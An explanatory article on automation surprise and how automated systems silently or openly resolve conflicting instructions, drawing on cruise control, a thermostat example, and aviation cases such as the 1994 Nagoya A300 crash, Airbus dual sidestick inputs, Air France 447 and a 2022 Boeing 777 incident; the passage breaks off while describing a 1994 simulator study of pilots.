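# Automation surprise and whether automated systems should announce how they resolve conflicting instructions

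## What are automation surprise and silent conflict resolution?

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. The term comes from research on airliners, where computers had taken over much of the routine flying by the late 1980s, but it also happens with cars, medical devices and heating controls. Conflicting instructions are one cause. A system may have a stored programme, a user's latest command and a limit set by a third party, and no single action will satisfy all of them. The system then resolves the conflict by some rule. If it does not signal that there was a conflict, the resolution is silent, and the user finds out only from what the system does next, if at all.

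Most automation surprises do little harm. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that the average pilot experienced about three a year, rarely with serious consequences. A few automation surprises have ended in fatal crashes, which is why aviation researchers developed most of the vocabulary for discussing the subject.

### The terms, on one cruise control

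A car's cruise control shows how the terms differ. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe a drive Degani took on a wet night. In traffic moving at about 40 mph, he switched on the cruise control and pressed the button that stores the current speed. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot, meaning to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a busy intersection. The car slowed as he expected until it was just below 40 mph. Then the cruise control took over again, the car jolted forward, and he lost control as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

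A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and how it interprets the next input. For example, lifting the foot from the accelerator lets the car slow down when the cruise control is off, but returns control of the speed to the system when it is engaged. An *indirect mode transition* is a mode change that the user did not directly command, made by the system's own logic or as a side effect of some other input. In Degani's car, this was the change from "overridden by the pedal" to "holding 40 mph". Andre and Degani point out that it was the device's only automatic transition, since every other mode change required the driver's hand or foot.

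A *mental model* is the user's working beliefs about what a system does, why, and what it will do next. By the time Degani reached the exit, his mental model was that of someone driving a car without cruise control. *Mode confusion* is a mismatch between what the system is actually doing and the mode the user believes is active, or what the user believes that mode does. Degani's mode confusion had begun miles earlier but had caused no problems until then. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Degani made a mode error when he lifted his foot and trusted the car to coast, and the jolt that followed was the automation surprise.

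The confusion is a condition, the error is an act and the surprise is an event, and they need not occur together. In an example from Andre and Degani, someone presses "mute" on a universal remote control that is still set to the video recorder, and the television stays loud. This is a mode error without an indirect transition, because the user chose the video mode and forgot it. Automation can also surprise someone who has made no error. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, reviewed 234 reports from 2012 in which airline crews described unexpected actions by their automatic flight systems. Of the 213 cases whose trigger they could identify, 24% apparently resulted from the flight automation or other equipment, and 66% involved the pilots' own actions.

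*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how that mode behaves, or failing to predict what comes next. Degani misidentified the mode, but another driver might know that the cruise control was engaged and still not know that it resumes by itself after the driver overrides it with the pedal.

Andre and Degani argue that better knowledge of the car would not have saved him. The switches were in the same position whether the cruise control was on with no speed stored or engaged but overridden by the driver's foot on the accelerator. A driver who understood the device perfectly but didn't remember the last button press could not have told from the controls what the car would do when he lifted his foot. To predict what a device will do, a user needs both a correct model of it and correct information about its current state.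 Trippe and Mauro make the same distinction for pilots, attributing surprise either to a wrong model of the automation or to wrong information applied to a correct model.

### Where the ideas came from

In the 1980s airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, which replaced dials with computer screens and let crews program a whole route in advance. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews flying one of them, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable, but that it also made new and more serious forms of human error possible.

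The questions he reported from the cockpit became the standard way of putting the problem: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots through the 1990s, added "how did I get into this mode?" A version of that question became the title of their best-known paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). In it they argued that flexible automation places demands on its users, because someone who can choose among many modes must also know how each works and keep track of which one is active. With Charles Billings, they then wrote a handbook chapter titled *Automation surprises* (1997). Andre and Degani, writing in the same year, called the phrase "ill-defined yet commonly used".

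*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces automation surprise to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. A mode error or an indirect mode change can create this gap. The crew generally notices it from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model is incomplete, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

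People can disagree about whether that makes the surprise a lapse on the pilot's part. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation surprise*, tested two accounts against each other in a field study. One starts from an individual's cognition and a norm it should have met, and the other from sensemaking, roughly the continuing effort to fit events into a story that makes sense. A designer who accepts the first account will try to fix the problem through training and vigilance, while one who accepts the second will look more closely at what the system gave the pilot to work with.

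### Three instructions and one thermostat

*Conflicting instructions* are two or more instructions, in force at the same time, that a system cannot fully carry out together. For ten miles, Degani's car had a stored command to drive at 40 mph while the driver pressed the accelerator to go 60. A *resolution rule* is the rule by which a system settles such a conflict. In this car, the accelerator overrode the stored command only while the driver pressed it, and the stored command stayed in force. The driver was no longer aware of this rule.

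A home thermostat illustrates the range of possible rules. Suppose that its evening schedule sets 18 °C. The household has also joined an energy programme that lets the electricity supplier limit heating when demand is high, and tonight the supplier has capped the temperature at 19 °C. At half past six the resident feels cold and sets 21 °C. The schedule is compatible with the cap, but the resident's setting conflicts with both.

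| Resolution rule | Temperature | What a resident who hears nothing may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, programme first, then resident | 19 °C, the nearest to 21 that the cap allows | The boiler is too weak, or needs more time |
| Fixed priority, resident first | 21 °C | There is no cap tonight |
| Fixed priority, schedule first | 18 °C | The dial is broken |
| Latest command wins | 21 °C, until the schedule issues its next command at ten o'clock and the room drops to 18 °C | 21 °C is the new setting; later, that the heating has failed |
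| Blending, by averaging schedule and resident | 19.5 °C | The thermometer reads low |
| Refusing the new command | 18 °C | The button press did not register |
| Asking | 18 °C while the question is open, then 19 °C or 21 °C | Nothing, if the question reaches the resident; if it goes to someone else's phone, the same as for a refusal |

Fixed priority is three different rules, depending on whose instruction ranks first. Blending two instructions can violate another, even though it looks like the fair choice. If the resident's wish has weight *w* and the schedule has the rest, the target temperature is 18 + 3*w*. Equal weights give 19.5 °C, which breaks the cap. The blend stays within the cap only if the resident's weight is one third or less.

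The resident cannot tell from the temperature alone which rule the thermostat followed. A room that stays at 18 °C could mean that a schedule took priority, that the thermostat refused the command, that a question is waiting on somebody's phone, or that the boiler has failed. These cases look the same to the resident, as the two modes did to the driver with the switches, but each calls for a different response: changing the schedule, pressing again, finding the phone, or calling a repairer. Someone who guesses wrong may then make a true mode error. Believing that the heating is slow, the resident turns the dial up to 24 °C, which has no effect under the cap. When the cap expires at eight o'clock, the thermostat starts heating towards 24 °C, surprising the resident for the second time that evening.

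### Silent, displayed, announced, asked

Under the first rule in the table, the room will be at 19 °C in every case, and only what the resident learns about it varies.

In a *silent* resolution, the thermostat accepts the request for 21, perhaps shows "21" on its screen, and heats to 19. Displaying 21 is worse than a blank screen because it confirms the user's false belief that the thermostat will heat to 21.

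A *displayed* resolution appears on the screen, which might read 19 with a small leaf beside the number. This helps only a resident who looks at the screen and knows what the leaf means. Woods and Sarter distinguish the *availability* of data, its presence somewhere, from its *observability*, which concerns the mental work needed to interpret it. They rate the small mode labels on cockpit screens of the time very low on observability, and quote a pilot who said that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". The leaf makes the cap available but may do little to make it observable.

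An *announced* resolution includes a signal meant to draw attention. The thermostat chimes as the resident turns the dial and displays "Heating limited to 19 °C by your energy programme until 8 p.m." If the resident set it to 21 °C at noon and the cap began at 5 p.m., nobody would be at the dial to hear a chime, so the announcement would have to go to a phone or wait.

At the *asked* level, the system asks the resident whether to stay at 19 or go to 21 and drop out of tonight's event. Asking is both a resolution rule and a level of disclosure, because a question that reaches the right person reveals the conflict and settles it. The other rules can be combined with any of the three lower levels. Asking also needs a fallback rule for when nobody answers, which the system can apply silently or not.

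Each step up from silence takes more from the resident: a glance, then an interruption, then a decision.

### A correct resolution can still surprise

If the household joined the programme willingly, pays a lower tariff for it and can leave at any time, then 19 °C is the right temperature, but a resident who is told nothing is just as puzzled by the cold. Woods and Sarter list "performed as designed" among the stock replies they heard from developers after people and automation had failed to work together. The reply may be true, but it only addresses the rule itself, and the user's complaint was that nobody could see the rule at work.

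The pilots' reports support this. Trippe and Mauro note that in many of them the automation did what it was programmed to do, but the crew believed they had programmed something else. In 73 of the 140 cases that involved an action by the pilots, the crew had been trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. The instruction added a new command to a stored plan, as the resident's 21 does to the schedule. The proportions are rough because these are the crews' own accounts, and crews who blamed a faulty component rarely reported what the mechanics found.

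A system can also apply a sound rule to a situation it has misread. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) is about automation that does the "right" thing for a world other than the one it is in. For example, a cap of 19 °C may be reasonable for a household of healthy adults but too low when there is a newborn in the house whom no sensor detects. Besides preventing surprise, disclosure gives the person who knows the missing fact a reason to supply it.

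The absence of surprise also does not show that the rule was good. If a thermostat always puts the resident first, the resident will be comfortable at 21 °C that evening but surprised a month later by a bill without the discount. A thermostat that puts the schedule first and explains this clearly each time will surprise nobody after the first night, but the resident will still be cold. The choice of rule and the choice of how much to disclose therefore need separate arguments.

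Disclosure does not give the user any power over the result, either. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that people working alongside automation must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need. A resident who reads that heating is limited until eight, but finds no button for leaving the event, knows why the room is cold and will probably plug in an electric heater.

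## What has happened when aircraft controls settled opposing commands?

The best-documented cases of conflicting instructions come from aircraft, because flight recorders store what the pilots and computers commanded second by second. Accident reports describe two main kinds of conflict. In one, a pilot pushes the controls one way while the autopilot moves the aircraft another. In the other, two pilots move their controls at the same time without agreeing who is flying.

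Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, distinguish conflicts of aims from conflicts of information. In a conflict of aims, the parties have opposing goals, such as climbing to 6,000 feet and descending to 2,000. In a conflict of information, they have the same goal but different information. If both are aiming for 5,000 feet, but one's information puts the aircraft at 6,000 and the other's puts it at 4,000, they will steer in opposite directions. The struggle over the controls looks the same in both cases, but a conflict of aims calls for a decision about who has authority, while a conflict of information may disappear once the parties share their information.

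### Nagoya, 1994: a pilot against an autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya with 271 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission uses the voice and data recorders to reconstruct what followed. The crew could see the runway. The first officer had switched off both autopilots about two and a half minutes earlier and was flying by hand while the captain monitored him.

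At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the GO lever. This lever starts a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing, adds power and climbs away. On this aircraft it sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the knob. Engine power rose, and the flight director, which computes guidance for the pilots and autopilots, changed to go-around mode.

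The captain noticed within about five seconds. He pointed out that the first officer had triggered the lever, then said "disengage it". The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to return to the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway, but the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, somebody engaged both autopilots. The Japanese commission could not establish which pilot did this, though *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, names the first officer. The commission thought the crew may have wanted the autopilots' help in regaining the glide path.

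Because the flight director was still in go-around mode, the autopilots engaged in that mode too. The first officer was now commanding a descent to the runway while the autopilots were set to climb away from it.

How the aircraft settled this depended on two movable surfaces in its tail. The horizontal stabiliser is a large surface that tilts as a whole. Pilots or autopilots adjust it to hold the nose at a given angle without constant effort, which is called trimming. The elevator is a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser, and pilots move it directly with the control wheel. The stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, so moving the stabiliser by one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevator by one degree.

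In most autopilot modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel disengaged the autopilot, so the pilot's command prevailed. In the landing and go-around modes, however, the push overrode only the autopilot's control of the elevator. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept control of the stabiliser. When the first officer used the elevator to push the nose down, the autopilot therefore moved the stabiliser to bring the nose back up.

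| Seconds after the GO lever | Height | Autopilots | Elevator, nose-down | Stabiliser, where a larger minus figure is more nose-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,040 ft | Just engaged | 3.5° | −5.3° |
| About 31 | 880 ft | Engaged | 8.5° | −12.3°, close to its limit |
| 52 | 570 ft | Off | 9.9° | −12.3° |

This was a kind of blending, but nobody had chosen a compromise for the aircraft to aim at. Each party controlled one surface, and the aircraft's path depended on which surface had more effect at the time. At first their effects nearly cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then, as the first officer reduced power, began to descend, as the crew wanted. Meanwhile, the two surfaces were moving further apart.

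The first officer switched off both autopilots 44 seconds after he had triggered the lever. That ended the conflict, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had put it. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." An earlier setting was still in effect, as in Degani's car, which kept a stored speed after the driver had forgotten setting it.

As the aircraft slowed to 127 knots, the angle between its nose and the oncoming air passed 11.5°. This activated a protection called alpha floor, which automatically adds thrust to prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so a sudden increase in thrust also pitches the nose up. The stabiliser was already near its nose-up limit, so the added thrust made the crew's problem worse.

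The captain took over 58 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. He pushed the wheel fully forward and reduced power, but the aircraft began to climb from about 500 feet. "What's the matter with this?" he asked. Eight seconds after taking over, he gave up the landing and applied power for a go-around. The nose rose from 21.5° to more than 52° above the horizon, and the aircraft lost speed. It stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and dropped, hitting the ground close to the runway 100 seconds after the lever was triggered. The crash killed 264 people and seriously injured the seven survivors.

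### What the crew could see, hear and feel

The crew knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, so asking only whether the pilots could name the active mode would have revealed no problem. Each pilot's mode display showed GO AROUND, and a sound marked the change in landing capability four seconds after the lever moved. The captain told the first officer about the mode twice more, at 25 and 40 seconds.

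The pilots had trouble understanding what go-around mode did and how to leave it. The commission thought they had probably tried to leave it by pressing the button for landing mode, which could not cancel a go-around by itself. They first had to select a different mode for the aircraft's vertical path and another for its direction. The flight manual explained this badly and did not mention that if a pilot changed only the vertical mode, the words GO AROUND disappeared from the display while part of the function was still active.

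The manual was no clearer about pushing against the autopilot. It described the override as protection against an autopilot that was behaving abnormally, but it also warned that overriding the autopilot in landing or go-around mode could put the stabiliser dangerously out of position. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission observed that a pilot could read this as both recommending and prohibiting the override, since the manual did not explain how to tell the two situations apart. A separate function let pilots help the autopilot capture the glide path by pressing on the wheel, and a crew used to it might well have believed that they could push against the autopilot throughout an approach. The commission thought the captain might also have gained this belief from flying Boeing 747s.

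The first officer could feel that something was wrong because the wheel resisted him strongly. Sounds on the voice recorder suggest that he pressed the electric trim switch three times to relieve the force. The switch had no effect while an autopilot was engaged, and the aircraft apparently gave no indication that it had rejected his command. He did not tell the captain how heavy the wheel had become until he had switched off the autopilots, and the captain, whose hands were not on the wheel, kept telling him to push.

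Neither pilot appears to have known where the stabiliser was. Two indicators on the pedestal between the seats showed its position, and a striped trim wheel on each side of the pedestal turned as it moved. The indicators and wheels were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark. In the terms used earlier, the aircraft displayed the stabiliser's movement without announcing it.

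The A300-600 had an audible signal, known as the "whooler", that could have announced the stabiliser's movement. In the original design, it sounded whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving the surface. According to British investigators cited by the commission, the UK regulator had objected that the signal sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for a reduction. Airbus responded by removing the sound whenever the autopilot was in command, in every phase of flight, so the signal was silent when this crew needed it.

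The commission concluded that a continuous sound would have led the crew to recognise a significant change or suspect a fault in the automation. Nobody can test that conclusion, and the crew had already failed to make sense of a heavy control wheel and a mode that stayed engaged. Still, the captain's actions after he took over suggest that he did not know the stabiliser was out of position. The electric trim worked again once the autopilots were off, and holding the switch would have brought the stabiliser back, but he used it only in short bursts. The whooler does not sound during intermittent use, so it did not alert him then either.

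The aircraft also had no device to warn that a pilot and the autopilot were making opposing inputs. The commission listed twelve factors in the accident, including the lack of a direct alert to the dangerous stabiliser position, the placement of the GO lever, the captain's late decision to take over and poor coordination between the pilots.

### The fix that had not reached the aircraft

Airbus had known about the problem for nine years. In March 1985 the crew of an A300 pushed the nose down to continue a descent while the autopilot was holding an altitude. The autopilot ran the stabiliser to its nose-up limit, and the aircraft pitched up to 24° before the crew recovered. Airbus then developed the rule that a push of more than 15 kilograms disengages the autopilot, and the French authorities approved it in 1988. The rule did not apply in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic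 landing.

Two more crews then got into the same conflict during go-arounds, though both aircraft survived. At Helsinki in January 1989, a captain accidentally triggered the GO levers and pushed against the autopilot. The nose rose above 35° and the speed dropped to 94 knots before he recovered with the manual trim wheel. The FAA reports that at Moscow in February 1991, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88° and stalled, then dived and climbed again through four cycles, at one point reaching 11,755 feet. Its crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged.

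In June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin, a notice that tells airlines about a modification. With the new software, 15 kilograms of force disengaged the autopilot in go-around mode too, if the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", citing operational benefits or passenger comfort.

China Airlines received the bulletin at the end of July. It judged the work not urgent and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time that computer needed repair, which was a reasonable way to handle a minor improvement. The airline had sent eight such computers away for repair in 1992, but none needed it between the bulletin and the crash ten months later, so the aircraft was never modified. The commission attributed this partly to Airbus, which had sent operators summaries of the earlier incidents without properly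 explaining the technical background, and to the French authorities, which had not made the change compulsory.

The commission believed that the modified software would have disengaged the autopilots and prevented the dangerous trim. The first officer was already pushing when the autopilots engaged, so they would probably have disengaged before the stabiliser had moved far. This argument is stronger than the one about the missing sound because it does not depend on a stressed crew interpreting a signal correctly.

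The fix came quickly after the crash. In August 1994 the French authorities ordered airlines to make the change within 24 months. China Airlines had modified its aircraft by 7 September, and the FAA followed in November with a limit of 60 days.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended that pilots be able to take control safely by applying enough force, at any height and in any phase of flight. The fix had left a gap, since a modified aircraft could still end up in the same state below 400 feet. The commission also wanted Airbus to consider ways to prevent the stabiliser from moving against the elevator, and to study an alert for pilots when the stabiliser neared a dangerous position or kept moving for too long. The US National Transportation Safety Board made similar requests, including an adequate alert to stabiliser movement whatever the source of the command.

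Some of these recommendations would change the rule for resolving conflicting commands, and others would disclose how it works. The commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every situation, because people think less well under high stress, so it asked for a review of the automation's functions as well as its displays and warnings. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, automation again moved the stabiliser against the pilots, this time pushing the nose down.

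A rule that favours the pilot also needs to specify how long the pilot's choice lasts. In September 1993, the automatic flight system of an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around during an approach to Tahiti. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued to land, which overrode the automatic command but did not cancel it. According to the FAA, one lever slipped from his hand during the landing, and the system moved it to full forward thrust while other engines were in reverse. The aircraft swerved off the runway and stopped in a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries.

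Airbus's sidestick aircraft use a more explicit rule for conflicts between a pilot and an autopilot. According to FlyByWire Simulations' documentation for its simulated Airbus A320, the stick locks in its neutral position when the autopilot is engaged. If a pilot pushes hard enough, the stick unlocks, the autopilot disengages and the pilot gets control, with an alert that the autopilot is off. Conflicts between two pilots are harder to settle this way, because there is no general reason to prefer one pilot's commands over the other's.

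### Two sidesticks and one command

In an airliner with conventional controls, the captain and first officer each have a wheel on a column, and a linkage makes the two move together. Most Airbus models since the A320 have a sidestick beside each pilot, and moving one does not move the other. Only one pilot is supposed to fly at a time. If both move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs and limit the total to what one stick could command at full deflection. FlyByWire Simulations' *Lateral Console* gives the same rule for the larger A380.

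For example, −100 could represent a stick pushed fully forward, which commands nose down, and +100 a stick pulled fully back. The command is then the sum of the captain's and first officer's inputs, limited to the range from −100 to +100.

| Captain | First officer | Sum | Command sent on | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +40 | +40 | +40 | One pilot flies normally |
| −30 | +80 | +50 | +50 | The nose rises less than the first officer intends |
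| −60 | +60 | 0 | 0 | The inputs cancel, and neither pilot gets a response |
| +60 | +60 | +120 | +100 | Two pilots who agree command more than either intended |

Averaging the two stick inputs, as described earlier for the thermostat, would halve every input made by a pilot flying alone. Adding them avoids this problem because a stick at rest contributes nothing to the sum. The limit on the sum prevents two pilots together from commanding more than the system would accept from one.

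The disadvantages appear when both sticks move. In the third row, each pilot moves a stick a long way and the aircraft does nothing, which could also mean the stick has failed. A natural response is to push or pull harder, but if both pilots do so equally, the inputs still cancel. In the fourth row, both pilots react correctly to the same danger and the aircraft responds too strongly. Neither pilot can feel through the stick that the inputs are cancelling or adding together.

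When both pilots of an Airbus use their sticks at the same time, the aircraft announces the conflict with two green lights in front of them and a recorded voice saying "DUAL INPUT". An Airbus text reposted in the pilots' forum thread *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?* describes tests of visual, audible and tactile cues in which airline and union pilots took part. In the version tested, the lights began to flash once both sticks had been away from neutral for more than half a second. The stated aim was to prevent long periods of dual input. Pilots can tell from the spoken message that both sticks are in use, but not which way or how far the other pilot is moving one.

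A pilot can then replace the blending rule with a priority rule, using the red button on their stick that also disconnects the autopilot. Holding it down cancels the other stick's input, and if both pilots press their buttons, the last to do so has control. According to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*, a simulator enthusiast's guide, a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost authority, and a voice names the side that has priority. If the other stick is still away from neutral, a light also comes on in front of the pilot who has control. Holding the button long enough keeps the other stick off after release, which is useful if that stick has jammed. Pressing a takeover button reactivates it.

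The button works only if a pilot notices the conflict and chooses to end it. Airbus' training presentation *What about dual sidestick input* (2020) therefore teaches pilots to say aloud that they are taking priority, along with the technique for doing so.

Many dual inputs have little effect. *Dual inputs an underestimated phenomenon on aeroplanes with conventional flight controls*, published by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, draws on Airbus's classification of them. Some inputs by the monitoring pilot generally have only a minor effect on safety, unless the flying pilot notices unexpected behaviour, does not know why it is happening and tries to counter it. Airbus found that pilots made larger and longer stick movements when they reacted instinctively to an unexpected event. The conflicts that most need a clear signal are therefore likely to arise when both pilots are already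 startled.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard. The accident often comes up in arguments about independent sidesticks, which the aircraft had. The official account, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), starts instead with the airspeed measurements. As AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) relates, the agency said these became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path.

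The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. *Sustained Stall*, Lacagnina's article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes how the flight control system switched to a set of rules with fewer protections. The copilot who was flying was startled, and turbulence made the stick harder to use. While levelling the wings, he inadvertently commanded a steep nose-up pitch. The crew recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed but did not carry out the checklist for it. Their coordination broke down, and the aircraft stalled.

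The input that led to the stall therefore came from one pilot's stick. After the aircraft had stalled, both copilots moved their sticks at the same time for part of the descent, and control passed between them without clear calls. This probably made it harder for each to know what the other was doing, but it does not explain the stall.

The crew were also hearing a more urgent alarm, the stall warning. It sounded more than 70 times while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute, according to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* mentions one unbroken period of 54 seconds. Airbus gives the stall warning precedence over the "DUAL INPUT" voice, which is sensible because a stall is the more immediate danger. But both pilots may reach for the controls when an aircraft is in serious trouble, and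 they may then not hear the "DUAL INPUT" message. It is uncertain whether the stall warning masked that message at any point on flight 447. Any masking may have made little difference, since the crew did not respond effectively to the stall warning either.

Some pilots think a different control design would have helped. *Case Study Air France 447*, from Code7700, one writer's website for pilots, argues that linked sticks would have shown each pilot that the other was making contrary inputs, and why the aircraft was not responding as they intended. The captain, who returned to the cockpit during the descent, might also have seen the sticks move. This is plausible, but it assumes that two frightened people who feel a stick resisting them will correctly identify the cause. An incident thirteen years later shows that pilots can fail to do so.

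### Linked controls over Paris

On 5 April 2022 Air France flight 011, a Boeing 777 from New York with 177 passengers aboard, was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in cloud. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* records that the copilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. The approach had been stable, and the crew had disengaged the autopilot at 1,670 feet, according to FlightGlobal's report on the final investigation. The 777's two control columns are linked.

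The copilot then expressed surprise at how far the aircraft was banking, and he began a go-around. BEA's event page gives the bank at that time as 6°, while its summary in *Other reports* gives about 0.5° to the right. Both figures are small, and the investigators found no fault in the flight controls.

Both pilots then moved the controls. Bloomberg's *Opposing Pilot Inputs Likely Behind Air France 777 Landing Scare* (2022) quotes the preliminary report, in which the captain held his column slightly nose-down while the copilot made "several, more pronounced, nose-up inputs". The link between the two columns gives way if the opposing forces on them exceed about 50 pounds, so they can move separately until the forces drop and they reconnect. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots acted on the controls together for 53 seconds, and the columns were out of step for 12 of those. The wheels that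 control roll also separated briefly, twice.

The crew reported that the aircraft was failing to respond and did not describe a disagreement between two people. In a radio recording quoted in The National's *Air France pilots pulled in opposite directions in Paris landing scare* (2022), the captain told the control tower that the jet was "all over the place", and a pilot said "stop, stop" in the background. The crew then regained control and landed from a second approach.

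For about 41 of the 53 seconds, the two columns moved together in pitch, so each pilot could in principle feel what the other was doing. That did not stop the conflict. A pilot can feel a force on a linked column without knowing whether it comes from the other pilot, a fault or an autopilot. The first officer at Nagoya also felt strong resistance and went on pushing.

Linked columns and separate sidesticks give pilots different cues before a conflict becomes severe. A pilot with a linked column may feel the other pilot's small correction at once, without having to interpret a voice or look at a light, and may also see the column move. A pilot with a separate sidestick feels nothing of the other's input and depends on the lights, the voice alert and what the other pilot says. On the 777, touch becomes less informative under strong opposing forces, because the link then lets the columns move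 apart.

Two events cannot establish which arrangement is safer. Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings in cruise and then stalled, whereas the 777 had no technical fault and was in a go-around near the ground. The crews, the weather and the time available also differed, so we cannot conclude that the 777 landed safely because its controls were linked, or that the A330 was lost because its sticks were separate. The largest gap in the evidence is the cases that nobody investigates. If a captain touches a linked column, the first officer feels it and lets go, and the flight continues normally, there may be no report. Comparing the designs would require data on how often dual inputs occur in ordinary flights and how long they last, or simulator trials that gave similar crews the same surprise with each type of control. The 777 incident does show that a mechanical link is not enough to prevent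 such conflicts.

FlightGlobal reports that BEA also highlighted three incidents in which the pilots' controls separated after a captain intervened to avert what seemed an imminent danger. One had occurred a day before the Paris go-around, when the captain of an Air Tahiti ATR 72, a propeller airliner, intervened to avoid a hard touchdown. The separation is irreversible on the ATR, whereas pilots on the 777 can restore the link by relaxing their grip. The final report on the 777, as quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Dual Input*, found that crews knew little about this. Pilots who do not know that the columns can separate have no reason to consider it when the aircraft stops responding as they expect.

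## How do users build a model of an automated system, and how do they lose it?

A pilot can fly a whole career without feeling linked controls separate, because they separate only when two people pull hard against each other. Automated systems also have many features that matter only in unusual circumstances. Users may learn about these features from a course or manual, or by coming across them in use. How much they learn from use depends on feedback, meaning any sign of what the system is doing and why, because feedback lets them compare what happened with what they expected.

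Training tends to cover the common cases. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, observed airline pilots training on the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. The course taught "recipes" for particular tasks. Pilots learned to operate the system in standard situations, but the course didn't give them an overall picture of how its parts affected one another.

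Pilots learned some of the rest by flying the aircraft in service. But they had little time to explore the system or work out why it had surprised them, and they could avoid whatever they didn't understand. There were at least five ways to change altitude, and a pilot who was comfortable with two of them had little reason to learn the others. Drivers usually get no training in their car's assistance features, so they depend even more on learning through use.

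If a thermostat heats to 19 °C and displays a message about the energy programme's cap, a resident can learn the rule in one evening. Without the message, the resident knows only that the room is cold, which could have several explanations. Sarter and Woods point out that when feedback is weak, users need a better model to work out what the system is doing, but have less information from which to build one.

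### The arithmetic of rare conflicts

Suppose that 1% of uses of a system involve a conflict between instructions, and that each use is independent. The chance of meeting no conflict in *n* uses is then 0.99^*n*. After 100 uses, about 37% of users will not have met a conflict.

| Conflicts met in 100 uses | Share of users |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

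Users often can't work out the rule from one conflict, and after 100 uses only about a quarter of them have seen two or more. It takes 299 uses for 95% of users to have seen at least one, or about ten months for someone who adjusts the thermostat once a day.

These figures assume that users notice every conflict, but they will miss some if the system resolves conflicts silently. If they notice, say, one in five, the chance that a given use teaches them anything about conflicts falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 82% of users will get through 100 uses without learning that conflicts occur. The more conflicts users miss, the lower that chance becomes.

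When conflict rates differ between users, more users never meet a conflict. If half the users never face one and the other half face one in 2% of uses, the average is still 1%, but 57% of all users will meet none in 100 uses. People who often meet conflicts may learn the rule well, while everyone else doesn't know there is one.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

In an experiment published in a journal in 1994, Sarter and Woods deliberately tested pilots on unusual cases. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about an hour. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged 1,011 hours in glass cockpits, and the other six were just finishing their training on the type. An instructor sat in the second seat and played the air traffic controller, while an observer took notes and introduced faults. During quiet periods, the researchers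 asked the pilots what the system would do next or how they would handle events there was no time to simulate.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 showed gaps in their knowledge.

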